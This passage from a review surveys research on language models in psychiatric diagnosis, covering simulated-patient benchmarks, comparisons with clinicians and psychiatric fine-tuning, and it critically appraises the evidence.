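PSYCHE, which a Korean-led team published in 2025, gives the simulated patient a profile with both a clinical history and behavioural traits, so that researchers can check an interviewer's findings against it. In *PsyInterviewee*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such patients keep to the facts in their profiles over 25 exchanges. They wrote 30 profiles, 24 of them from LingxiDiagBench's artificial cases, and compared PSYCHE and three other simulators with their own, which checks each reply against the profile before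 sending it. One judge model gave PSYCHE 2.5 out of 5 and the new simulator 4.0, and a second gave them 2.1 and 3.1.

PSYCHE's patients were almost perfectly consistent with what they had said earlier but did worst on whether the profile supported what they said, because they invented details and then kept to them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PSYCHE, because Zhang and colleagues had to adapt a third party's reconstruction of it. But even their own simulator got only 2.3 for factual support from the stricter judge, so unsupported symptoms are probably common in most of these tests. These symptoms will matter more as researchers train models on simulated patients, as in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), since a model can learn to ask questions that only work on a simulator that readily confirms symptoms.

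### Newer models and stricter simulators

The models in LingxiDiagBench date from early 2026 or before, and several are the smaller, cheaper versions of their families. The team runs a public leaderboard and evaluates new entries on its own servers to keep the real cases and a hidden test set from leaking. With the default strategy, a model that can't put its reasoning between the required markers reverts to free-form questioning without warning, so a low score may be due to a formatting failure.

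For newer models, the best evidence comes from other simulators. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the DSM criteria to build 345 simulated patients covering 23 disorders. The program matches each of the doctor's questions to an item in the patient's hidden profile and gives the patient agent only that item. If nothing matches, the patient denies the symptom or is unsure. A vague question therefore yields nothing, and the researchers can trace every piece of evidence to the question that produced it. The patients have American personas, so these results concern interviewing in general and not a particular language.

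| Doctor model | Correct diagnosis | Average exchanges | Share of required evidence collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 8.4 | 69% |
| GPT 5.4 | 73.9% | 15.1 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 7.3 | 67% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.1% | 11.5 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.5% | 19.4 | 63% |

The top three models are too close in accuracy to rank, though GPT 5.4 took twice as many exchanges as Gemini. Llama used nearly all of its 20 exchanges and still had the lowest accuracy, so longer interviews did not always lead to more accurate diagnoses. The last column covers the evidence that the criteria require for the diagnosis each model gave, whether or not it was correct. Even the best models gave a diagnosis with more than a quarter of that evidence missing.

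These scores are about twice as high as the twelve-way results in Chinese, although there are more disorders to choose from. Newer models explain part of the difference. But the DIPSY patients are also based directly on the manual, each with one disorder and a full set of criteria, and outpatients in Shanghai rarely fit a diagnosis so neatly. The results also depend on which model plays the patients. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played them instead of GPT 5.6 Terra, GPT 5.4 stopped after 10.6 exchanges on average and was 69.6% accurate.

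For a test in Persian, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, turned Chinese hospital records from MentalDx Bench into detailed patient profiles that specified whether the patient would volunteer each fact or had to be asked. To check the patients, two psychology experts interviewed 30 of them without knowing the diagnosis, and their first choice was right for 29. When a model played the patients from the raw records instead, the experts were right for 24, and they noted in 11 of the 30 interviews that the patient gave away too much. The LingxiDiagBench team reports no such check, so it is unclear how many of its patients a psychiatrist could have diagnosed.

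GPT-5.6 Terra then interviewed 81 other simulated patients in Persian, with a limit of 16 exchanges. With a plain prompt, it put the correct ICD-11 code first for 42 of them (51.9%). With a private notepad, written advice from clinicians and a tool for looking up ICD-11 entries, it did so for 49 (60.5%). The margin of error on each figure is about 11 percentage points, so the difference is only weak evidence that these additions help. Retrieval also improved results in the artificial Chinese cases.

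The two versions also interviewed 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Psychologists who read the transcripts rated the version with tools higher for rapport and flow, but slightly lower for diagnostic questioning (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). The psychologists based their own diagnoses on the same transcripts, so they could not have known about a symptom the model never asked about.

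## Models compared with psychiatrists, and psychiatrists using models

A model that diagnoses 70% of cases correctly is doing badly if psychiatrists get 90% on the same cases, and well if they get 55%. Few benchmarks in this field report how psychiatrists did on the same cases. Sun and colleagues, who used by far the largest set of hospital records, had no psychiatrist diagnose from the same notes. A figure from another study is a poor substitute, because agreement between doctors varies widely across sets of cases.

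The time psychiatrists would need is one reason for the gap, though not a very good one. In a Chinese study described below, psychiatrists working alone took six to nine minutes per case. At nine minutes, reading all 9,923 of Sun and colleagues' records once would take nearly 1,500 hours, but a random sample of 400 would take 60 hours and be enough to estimate the psychiatrists' accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

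In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 300 senior medical students in Shandong answer 1,737 questions between them. Each student answered about 35 questions, and each question received six answers. But students are a low bar for a test of psychiatric skill.

### Rating symptoms from German interviews

The most detailed comparison with clinicians tested the step before diagnosis, which is recording the patient's mental state. Psychiatrists in German-speaking countries often do this with the AMDP system, a list of 100 defined symptoms. The rater marks each symptom as absent, present or "not assessable", which means the interview did not give enough information.

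For *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) filmed three interviews in German. The same trained person played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia without a script, after about an hour's briefing for each role. Using an actor allowed the team to send the transcripts to commercial AI companies, which current regulations forbid for interviews with real patients.

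In all, 108 clinicians from three German hospitals watched one or more of the videos and filled in the form within 15 minutes of finishing. Ten models read corrected transcripts instead. The reference standard was the unanimous judgment of three senior psychiatrists who help write and teach the AMDP manual and spent about three hours on each video. The figures below are for models that had the AMDP definitions in the prompt.

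| Interview | Clinicians, average | Clinicians, range | GPT-5.1 | Ten models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 36–89% | 81% | 70% |
| Mania | 68% | 37–83% | 76% | 65% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% | 36–79% | 60% | 50% |
| All three | 68% | 36–89% | 72% | 61% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 72%, and GPT-5.1 did better than 64% of the clinicians. None of GPT-5.1's three leads was statistically significant after Lenz and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. They also chose the best of ten models after seeing the results, so they call their figures upper bounds. The average model did worse than the average clinician.

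Half of the clinicians had three years' experience of psychiatry or less, and 71% were still in specialist training. About a third reported that German was not their native language, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the native speakers.

A group of clinicians did better than its average member. Taking the clinicians' most common answer for each symptom gives 69 errors in 300, or 77% correct, while GPT-5.1 made 84 errors, although its answers were themselves a majority vote over three attempts. GPT-5.1 would therefore have been an above-average member of this group but a worse judge than the group as a whole. The two also made different errors:

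| Type of error | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rated a symptom that the experts called not assessable | 33 | 44 |
| Answered "not assessable" when the experts gave a rating | 37 | 5 |
| Confused present and absent | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 69 |

Lenz and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to infer too much from an interview while the model holds back. Their claim about clinicians fits the counts well, but their claim about the model is only partly right, because GPT-5.1 guessed almost as often as it wrongly held back.

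Some of GPT-5.1's caution was reasonable, because it had only a transcript and nine of the symptoms, such as blunted affect, restlessness and mannerisms, have to be judged by watching the patient. It marked 17 of the 27 ratings for these symptoms as not assessable, and in the schizophrenia interview it got none of the nine right. Without these nine symptoms, its accuracy rises to 85% for depression, 81% for mania and 66% for schizophrenia. The clinicians had an advantage on these symptoms, but they would also have it in any clinic that gave a model only a transcript.

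The study's main weakness is that it used only three interviews. Having 108 clinicians makes the human average fairly precise, but it doesn't increase the number of patients. The clinicians also rated the schizophrenia interview the least authentic of the three, at 7.1 out of 10, so its low scores may partly reflect the acting.

### Specialists' scores on diagnostic cases

An early comparison in Chinese used models that are now long out of date. Li, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the performance of ChatGPT GPT-4, Bard, and Llama-2*, gave three models Taiwan's 2022 licensing exam for psychiatrists, written in traditional Mandarin. GPT-4 scored 69, above the pass mark of 60, while Google's Bard scored 36 and Meta's Llama 2 scored 25. According to *AI in Psychiatric Education and Training From 2016 to 2024*, a review, Bard lost many marks by refusing questions about suicide and domestic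 violence.

Li and colleagues then gave the models ten advanced questions on differential diagnosis, which 24 experienced psychiatrists also answered. The psychiatrists averaged 6.1, while GPT-4 scored 5, Bard 3 and Llama 2 scored 1. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 came close to the psychiatrists, and its score was within one standard deviation (1.9) of their average. But the margin of error on 5 out of 10 is about 31 percentage points, so the test could hardly have distinguished a mediocre model from a good one. The psychiatrists' average is the more lasting result, since even experienced specialists missed about four questions in ten.

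Models soon did much better on the exam. *Assessing the Performance of Chatbots on the Taiwan Psychiatry Licensing Examination* tested 22 chatbots on the 100 questions of the 2024 exam. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 85, and every chatbot released after February 2024 passed. The pass mark is a rough measure of human performance, though, and passing does not show whether the models had also caught up with specialists on differential diagnosis.

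In an earlier study, leading psychiatrists from several countries diagnosed two written cases on the schizophrenia spectrum, one obvious and one subtle, and only 33% got both right. Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025), in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, gave the same two cases to nine models. The six larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, got both right. The three small ones recognised the obvious case but mistook the subtle one for a depressive disorder.

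Raballo and colleagues compare the larger models to the top third of the experts. But with two cases, that third need not be an elite. If every expert had the same chance of getting each case right, the chance that would produce the observed result is:

√0.33 ≈ 0.57

A group of equally skilled experts, each right 57% of the time, would also split this way. Both correct answers were on the schizophrenia spectrum, so the test could not show whether a model diagnoses such disorders too often. The cases had been online since 2024, so they may have been in the models' training data.

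*Promises and pitfalls of large language models in psychiatric diagnosis* (Bang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with 11 residents, who are doctors in specialist training. GPT-4 had a higher F1 score on diagnosis (63.41% against 47.43%) and was more accurate on knowledge questions (85.05% against 62.01%). But its error rate on comorbidity, the presence of more than one disorder, was 30.48%, against 0.87% for the residents. The models in *MENTALBENCH* also had trouble judging how many diagnoses the evidence supported. Because an unnecessary second diagnosis can lead to an unnecessary prescription, GPT-4's higher F1 score does not make it the safer diagnostician.

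These comparisons all used written or acted cases. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* is closer to practice because it used interviews with 101 real cancer patients in South Korea. Specialists in the mental health of cancer patients rated 39 items during each interview, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the same items using Korean instructions. Clinicians reviewed the disagreements and separated ambiguous ones from definite errors, which is fairer than counting every difference from a single specialist as a model error. But the study used the specialists' ratings as the reference standard, so it measures how well a model reproduces a specialist's judgement without showing whether a second specialist would do so better.

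### Sixty psychiatrists with and without GPT-4

A model that performs worse than a specialist might still help that specialist. To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 60 psychiatrists, 20 at each of three levels of experience, and drew 100 of the 300 hospital cases in *PsychBench*. Each psychiatrist worked on ten cases, giving a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis and a choice of medication, both alone and with GPT-4's answers to consult. Two specialists, both among the paper's authors, marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. They used seven scales from 1 to 5, for a maximum total of 35.

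| Psychiatrists | Score alone | Score with GPT-4 | Gain | p-value | Seconds per case alone | Seconds per case with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (under 5 years) | 22.85 | 26.25 | 3.4 ± 2.6 | 0.013 | 535.7 | 292.6 |
| Intermediate (5–10 years) | 26.35 | 27.9 | 1.55 ± 2.8 | 0.276 | 337.0 | 217.4 |
| Senior (over 10 years) | 29.0 | 30.2 | 1.2 ± 2.0 | 0.242 | 524.2 | 399.6 |

The margins of error are not in the paper, but one can work back to them from the p-values, assuming ordinary t-tests. For the juniors, a p-value of 0.013 corresponds to a gain of about 2.6 standard errors:

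- standard error: 3.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.3
- margin: 2.0 × 1.3 ≈ 2.6

Only the junior psychiatrists clearly improved with GPT-4, scoring about as high as the intermediate group did alone. The intermediate and senior groups may have gained nothing, but the intermediate group could also have gained more than 4 points, so the study does not show that experienced psychiatrists get no benefit. It also does not firmly show that juniors benefit more, because their gain was 2.2 points larger than the seniors', with a margin of error of about 3.3 points.

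Psychiatrists at all levels mostly diagnosed the patient correctly without GPT-4, which left little room for improvement. GPT-4's clearest benefit was more thorough differential diagnoses, which improved significantly in the junior and intermediate groups.

Juniors' marks for choosing a suitable drug rose by 14%. One junior had missed that a patient had already taken an adequate dose of the antidepressant venlafaxine for six months with little effect. A model can pick out this kind of detail from a long record. Juniors also did better at avoiding unsafe drugs, but those gains could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for accuracy and 0.08 for completeness).

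Adherence to medication guidelines did not improve in any group, which Wang and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's weak knowledge of the guidelines. This gap is a serious limitation in an assistant for junior doctors, who are most likely to need reminding of what the guidelines recommend.

### What the design leaves open

The order in which the psychiatrists worked makes the results hard to interpret. Six psychiatrists handled each case, but the study collected 12 answers to it, so each psychiatrist must have answered it twice. Wang and colleagues write that in the assisted condition the psychiatrists "modified their answers" after consulting GPT-4's, which suggests that they worked alone first. If so, some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. A control group that reviewed its answers without a model would have let the study measure this effect.

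The time savings are even more doubtful. A psychiatrist who has already read a long record and made a diagnosis will be quicker the second time, with or without help. If the assisted answers were revisions, the juniors' total time per case was:

535.7 + 292.6 = 828.3 seconds

That is 55% longer than working alone. To measure any time saved, the researchers would have needed to give each psychiatrist different cases in the two conditions, with half of the psychiatrists using the model first.

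The groups were also small. All six average scores are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each psychiatrist had received a single whole-number mark. Averages of 200 marks, one per case, would be unlikely to all be multiples of 0.05. The comparison for each level of experience therefore probably uses 20 pairs of marks.

GPT-4's own answers were not marked on the same scale, so it is unclear whether a junior psychiatrist with GPT-4 does better than GPT-4 alone. Like the models in the earlier test, the psychiatrists worked from finished records and could not question a patient.

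### A prospective study in Chinese practice

The same research group has since tested a model with doctors at work. *A domain-adapted large language model to support clinicians in psychiatric clinical practice* (Wang, Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes PsychFound, a 7-billion-parameter model that the group trained on psychiatric texts and 64,588 Chinese hospital records. In a prospective two-arm study, resident psychiatrists who used it conducted better consultations, made more accurate diagnoses, chose more appropriate drugs and spent less time on documentation than those who did not (p < 0.01 for all four).

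A prospective study is much stronger evidence than a test on old records, because the doctors face new patients and the ordinary pressures of a clinic. The strength of this evidence depends on how the residents ended up in each arm. If the more motivated or better supervised residents used the model, they would probably have done better anyway. The p-values show only that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, not how large they are or what caused them. The developers also tested their own product, so a trial by an independent team would be more convincing.

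All four measures concern the doctor's work. A more accurate diagnosis should help the patient, but a trial would have to follow patients for months to show whether they recovered sooner, returned to hospital less often or had fewer side effects. PsychFound is also a domain-adapted model, so its results are only indirect evidence of how a general-purpose model would affect the same residents' work.

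### Following a wrong suggestion

A model's advice can correct a doctor or mislead one, and an average score shows only the net effect. By the earlier estimate, GPT-4 named the wrong disorder for about 27% of the *PsychBench* patients. If the 100 sampled cases were typical, each psychiatrist in the study would have seen two or three wrong diagnoses among ten. The published scores combine these cases with the rest, so readers can't tell how often a psychiatrist gave up a correct answer for GPT-4's wrong one.

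In a study by Bang and colleagues, residents performed significantly better with GPT-4's guidance and did not make more critical errors. Their answers also became more like GPT-4's. The proportion of all the different answers given by either the residents or the model that both gave (the Jaccard index) rose from 0.26 to 0.42. But GPT-4 had outscored the residents, so copying it uncritically would also have raised their scores. The absence of extra critical errors is a better sign than the higher scores that they used some judgement.

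Lenz and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much a model could help when clinicians disagree. They formed 2,091 pairs from their clinicians' ratings. The two members of a pair disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings, and the researchers settled these disagreements in three ways: by picking one of the two ratings at random, by using a board-certified psychiatrist's rating, or by using GPT-5.1's rating. The table shows how often each method gave the right answer.

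| Interview | Random choice | Board-certified psychiatrist | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

The random baseline is easy to beat, because two different ratings can't both be right and choosing between them at random succeeds at most half the time. The comparison with board-certified psychiatrists is more meaningful, but only eight or nine took part for the first two interviews and three for the schizophrenia interview. Averaged over the three interviews, GPT-5.1 beat the random choice by 21 points. That gain applies to only about a third of the ratings, so it amounts to roughly 7 points on the whole form.

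No clinician in this simulation saw GPT-5.1's rating. In practice, a doctor might reject good advice or accept bad advice, and two doctors who agreed on a wrong answer would have no reason to consult the model.

Bad advice can also be hard to notice. On *PsychFound*'s Hugging Face page, the developers include a sample report on a 26-year-old woman with repeated depression. Her record mentions two to three weeks of unusually high mood and energy in 2013, so the model reasonably diagnoses bipolar disorder. But the section that rules out ordinary depression says she has "no history of manic or hypomanic episodes", which, if true, would remove the reason for the diagnosis. The report also counts her response to the antidepressant escitalopram as evidence of bipolar disorder, although the drug is a standard treatment for ordinary depression. Because the headings are orderly and the conclusion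 may well be right, a resident in a hurry could easily sign the report without noticing the contradiction.

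## Whether models trained on psychiatric data do better

PsychFound, the model whose sample report contradicted itself, is one of several that research groups in China have trained on psychiatric material. Most of these groups broadly argue that general-purpose models misread symptoms, confuse subtypes of a disorder and miss local conventions because their training text contained little clinical psychiatry. They expect further training on such text to correct these mistakes.

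Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for training models on psychiatric data in *PsychBench*, their benchmark of 300 hospital records. They attribute the low diagnostic scores to a lack of in-depth psychiatric training. They argue that general-purpose models know the guidelines but lack clinical experience, which real records would supply. They also doubt that better prompts would be enough, because psychiatrists develop their reasoning over years of practice and don't follow a fixed chain of steps. Sun and colleagues, who built MentalDx Bench, put more of the blame on reasoning. They think general-purpose models go straight from a symptom to a familiar label, whereas a psychiatrist lists candidate disorders and rules them out one by one.

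The mistakes are well documented. Xu and colleagues tested 15 models in Chinese and found that the models confused anxiety with PTSD. In another exam, most models gave the wrong cut-off for a Chinese version of a symptom questionnaire. It is harder to show that missing clinical data causes the mistakes and that supplying the data corrects them.

### How researchers adapt a model

Developers train models on psychiatric data in several ways, often in combination. In continued pretraining, they train the model to predict the next fragment of text in a large body of medical or psychiatric writing, just as in its original training. In supervised fine-tuning, they use pairs of inputs and ideal answers, such as a patient's record and the correct diagnosis, and adjust the model's parameters until its answers resemble the ideal ones. Many groups use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing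 resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the better ones. Lin and colleagues use it to improve psychiatric reasoning in small models. Sun and colleagues reward each stage of a diagnosis separately:

- category: 1 if the broad category is right, otherwise 0
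- shortlist: 1 − (rank − 1) ÷ 4 if the right disorder is among the first four candidates, otherwise 0
- final diagnosis: 1 if right, otherwise 0
- reward = a × category + b × shortlist + c × final diagnosis

Suppose that the weights a, b and c are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An answer with the right category, the right disorder second on the shortlist and the wrong final diagnosis earns 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0 = 0.425. The program collects several answers to the same case and compares each reward with the average of the group:

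- advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Sun and colleagues also change the weights during training, so that the category counts most early on and the shortlist and final diagnosis count for more later.

### Whether missing clinical data causes the mistakes

Wang and colleagues' own error counts only partly support the idea that the models lack psychiatric knowledge. In one *PsychBench* task, the models answered questions about long records covering several phases of an illness. Lack of knowledge, such as not recognising an abnormal test result, caused 11% of the errors. Another 42% concerned changes over time, and 39% came from questions that required summarising information from across the record. In the differential diagnosis task, 21% of the errors came from misunderstanding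 the diagnostic criteria, 33% from misjudging the course of the illness and 26% from misjudging symptoms.

Some of these errors seem to come from difficulty reading long documents. Accuracy dropped the most when the answer to a question lay between 20% and 40% of the way into a record. Researchers call this weakness "lost in the middle", and it also occurs outside medicine, so training on psychiatric records might not fix it. But difficulty with long documents is hard to separate from a lack of psychiatric knowledge, because psychiatrists read long records well partly by knowing which details matter.

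Format also affects scores, though it has little to do with clinical experience. Adding one solved example to the prompt clearly improved the models' summaries of patient records, including their use of professional terms. In the differential diagnosis task, an example barely changed the accuracy of the main diagnosis and slightly lowered that of the alternative diagnoses. The models could therefore pick up the conventions of Chinese psychiatric notes from one example without getting better at diagnosis.

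### Models trained on general medical text

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of further training directly, by comparing the general-purpose Chinese model Baichuan2 with HuatuoGPT2, a version of it trained further on broad medical text. HuatuoGPT2 did as well as or slightly better than Baichuan2 on most measures. Its clearest gains were in picking the main diagnosis from 26 broad categories and in naming drugs that the hospital had prescribed. It did no better than Baichuan2, or slightly worse, when choosing from 77 detailed codes. Both diagnostic tasks used the same patients, so a gain on only one of them is weak evidence of better diagnostic skill.

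Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't learn psychiatry's terminology and way of reaching decisions from broad medical text on the internet, and that developers need psychiatric records, guidelines and research papers. That is plausible, but their comparison can't confirm it because it included no model trained on psychiatric records.

Two newer medical models, Baichuan's M2 and M3, did no better than Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3-32B in *LingxiDiagBench*, the Chinese consultation benchmark by a different group of Xu and colleagues. All three models read the same 1,000 artificial conversations.

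| Model | Parameters | Two-way | Four-way | Twelve-way, first answer right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 82.7% | 43.8% | 47.0% | 0.506 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 235 billion | 81.6% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 0.476 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 32 billion | 80.3% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 0.461 |

The clearest gap is in the twelve-way task, where Qwen3-32B beat the much larger M3 by 7.7 points, with a margin of error of 4.3. But Qwen3-32B had also written these conversations, playing both doctor and patient, and a model may interpret text in its own style more accurately. That can't fully explain its lead, because it also had the best overall score on transcripts of real consultations. In the simulated interviews, it beat both medical models under three of the four questioning strategies, but M3 was ahead by 2.2 points when the models followed a fixed tree of symptoms.

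The benchmark didn't include versions of M2 or M3 without the medical training, so its results can't show whether that training helped or hurt. They show only that a hospital choosing among these three models would have had no reason to prefer the medical ones.

On MentalDx Bench, the order is reversed. M2 named the right disorder for 44.4% of patients and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B for 31.0%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But Qwen3-32B's result looks odd, because it recognised only one of the 64 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and was less accurate on broad categories than Qwen2.5-14B, an older model less than half its size. The scoring program accepted only exact names, so a formatting problem may have greatly lowered Qwen3-32B's score.

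Sun and colleagues' results can also be used to compare some models before and after further training. ClinicalGPT-R1 and the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 both started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the larger HuatuoGPT-o1 started from Qwen2.5-72B. MentalSeek-Dx is the team's own model.

| Adapted model | Type of training | Right disorder before | Right disorder after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
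| ClinicalGPT-R1 | General medicine | 14.8% | 10.5% | −4.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | General medicine | 14.8% | 11.2% | −3.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | General medicine | 33.6% | 39.8% | +6.2 |
| MentalSeek-Dx-7B | Psychiatry | 14.8% | 67.6% | +52.8 |
| MentalSeek-Dx-14B | Psychiatry | 29.9% | 70.1% | +40.2 |

General medical training slightly lowered the small models' scores and raised the large model's, but all three changes were close to the margin of error (3.4 to 5.0 points). Psychiatric training had a much larger effect.

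### What MentalSeek-Dx learned

Sun and colleagues trained MentalSeek-Dx on 15,000 cases from one medical centre, none of which appear in MentalDx Bench. On that benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter version beat every general-purpose model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (59.7%), by at least 10 points. The margin of error was about 5 points. They also measured each stage of training separately.

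| Stage | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuned without the reasoning steps | 42.6% | 47.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the reasoning steps | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| With reward weights that change during training | 67.6% | 70.1% |

After direct training on the 15,000 cases, both models scored well below Claude. They overtook it only after training on written reasoning that went from symptoms to a shortlist of diagnoses and then to a final one. Reinforcement learning added 3 points to each model's score, and the changing weights added 2 or 3 more. Each of these gains is within the margin of error, although both models improved at every stage.

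MentalSeek-Dx was hardly better than Claude at naming the broad category (84.0% against 80.8%). It gained by telling apart the disorders within a category. The share of patients with the right disorder, among those with the right category, was:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 58.15 ÷ 80.76 = 72%
- MentalSeek-Dx-14B: 69.38 ÷ 83.99 = 83%

MentalSeek-Dx made 74 additional correct diagnoses, 53 of them in mood disorders, schizophrenia and related disorders, and neurocognitive disorders such as dementia, all areas where the general-purpose models were weak. It recognised only four of the 20 patients with bodily distress, while Claude recognised three, so the training did little to improve diagnosis of patients who describe their distress mainly in physical terms.

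It is less clear that the gain came from clinical experience. No psychiatrist labelled the 15,000 cases used to train MentalSeek-Dx. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 chose a category and a disorder for each one, using a knowledge base of definitions and diagnostic criteria. Before training, R1 also rewrote each record to fit its diagnosis, removing or adjusting symptoms that did not match.

R1 scored 55.2% on MentalDx Bench, 15 points below MentalSeek-Dx, the model it had helped to train. The most likely reason is that R1 was given the criteria when it labelled the training cases, but got only lists of category and disorder names in the benchmark. If so, much of MentalSeek-Dx's lead may come from learning the ICD-11 criteria and a method for applying them. Giving Claude or R1 the same knowledge base during the test would show how much of the lead remains, but Sun and colleagues do not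 report doing this.

Twelve medical experts also rated the models' reasoning without knowing which model had produced it, and they preferred MentalSeek-Dx to Claude and two other models on all four scales. Each expert gave one rating per scale, so this is modest support for the claim that MentalSeek-Dx reasons more like a psychiatrist.

### Posts, patients' writing and exam questions

Zhai and colleagues made a similar before-and-after comparison with MentalGLM, which is based on the general-purpose Chinese model GLM-4-9B. They trained it first on about 47,000 English examples translated into Chinese, mostly from Reddit and text messages, and then on 5,532 examples, nearly all from Weibo. GPT-4 wrote most of the explanations in the second set, modeled on 78 written by experts. The table gives F1 scores on Weibo posts, and the last column also includes a few posts translated from Reddit.

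| Training | Suicide risk | Cognitive distortions | Steps in a patient's thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated English data only | 66.3% | 15.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese data only | 81.6% | 70.7% | 77.7% |
| Both | 85.1% | 71.0% | 80.6% |

The model trained only on translated data scored 66.3% on suicide risk, the same as a program that labels every post high-risk. Nearly all the improvement came from a much smaller Chinese dataset. Adding the translated data raised scores by 0.4 to 3.5 points, which may be chance on test sets of this size. This matters to anyone planning to adapt a model for a language with few psychiatric datasets, because translating English data is the obvious shortcut.

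The chat version of MentalGLM also outperformed its starting model on the Wuhan patients' sentences described earlier, with an F1 score of 69.2% against 45.3%. This is evidence that its training carried over to new patients and a new kind of text. But the task was to sort sentences by the steps of a patient's thinking, not to diagnose anyone, and the starting model had to follow an unfamiliar labelling scheme without examples. A Chinese version of Llama 3 that Zhai and colleagues trained on only the Chinese data reached 64.3%.

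Some evidence on continued pretraining comes from models with only 110 million parameters. Researchers continued pretraining Chinese MentalBERT on a large collection of Chinese mental health text, then trained it for each task. It beat the best of three similar models without this extra pretraining by 1.5 points on suicide risk, 1.0 on cognitive distortions and 1.3 on the steps in a patient's thinking. Continued pretraining on psychiatric text seems to help a little, but training on labelled examples of the task helps far more.

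Hu and colleagues built PsycoLLM, a counselling model, by training Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B on about 155,000 questions and answers from Chinese counselling websites, 11,511 longer conversations written by another model, and 10,000 questions from psychology books. They compared models on questions from China's national counsellor exam. The first two columns below show scores averaged over ethics, theory and case questions.

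| Model | One right option | Several right options | Average | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsycoLLM | 72.3% | 51.1% | 61.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen1.5-14B (before training) | 64.0% | 36.6% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 23.8% | 49.9% | 60.5% |

PsycoLLM scored 11.4 points higher than its starting model under the strict rule and 6.1 points higher with credit for incomplete answers, so some of the gain came from learning to list every right option. GPT-4o did better than PsycoLLM on single-answer questions. On the 1,144 single-answer theory questions, the purest test of knowledge, the training added 1.9 points, less than the margin of error. PsycoLLM's training data included textbook exercises, some of which may resemble the exam questions.

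Two developers report gains on real patients. *Zhixin* describes a model fine-tuned on 6,780 pairs of a patient's main complaint and diagnosis from one specialised hospital, covering 29 disorders. Its overall accuracy was 18.54% higher than that of DeepSeek-R1 given three solved examples, but it was weaker on rare disorders. Thousands of examples from one hospital, unlike three, teach a model which diagnoses are common there. In *LingxiDiagBench*, this kind of knowledge was enough for a program that only counts words to match much larger language models.

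PsychFound is the most ambitious of these models. In evaluations by its developers, Wang and colleagues, it performed best overall of 22 models on three knowledge tests and five clinical tasks, and its clinical reasoning matched that of attending psychiatrists. The prospective study described earlier compared residents with and without PsychFound, so it can't show whether a strong general-purpose model would have helped them as much.

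### What a fair test would need

These studies suggest four requirements for a fair test:

- The researchers test the same model before and after the psychiatric training. Otherwise a difference may come from the starting model.
- The test patients come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Otherwise the model may profit from having learned that hospital's phrasing and its usual diagnoses.
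- The rivals include the strongest general-purpose models of the day, since a hospital could use one of those instead.
- The testers did not develop the model. Developers choose the benchmark, the prompts and the moment to stop training, and each choice can favour their own model without any intent to mislead.

| Test | Before and after | New hospital | Strong general-purpose rivals | Independent testers |
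|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT2 on *PsychBench* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baichuan-M2 and M3 on *LingxiDiagBench* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ClinicalGPT-R1 on MentalDx Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly (the testers built a rival) |
| MentalSeek-Dx on MentalDx Bench | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| MentalGLM on patients' sentences | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PsycoLLM on exam questions | Yes | No patients | Yes | No |

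Only the HuatuoGPT2 comparison meets all four requirements, and it showed no clear benefit. But HuatuoGPT2 is an old model with general medical training, so the result is weak evidence about psychiatric training. MentalSeek-Dx is marked "unclear" because its training cases came from one medical centre, which may be among the several partner centres that supplied the benchmark cases.

Independent testers found small gains or none, while developers found large ones. This could mean that developers' tests overstate their models' performance. It could equally mean that psychiatric training works and general medical training doesn't, because the independent tests covered only medical models and the developers' tests covered the psychiatric ones. An outside team could find out by running MentalSeek-Dx on the public *PsychBench* records. The team would have to convert between ICD-10 and ICD-11 codes,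 but that is little work compared with collecting new patients. Jin, Tan and Yang also list insufficient validation among the core challenges for language models in mental health in *Review on the Application of Large Language Models*.

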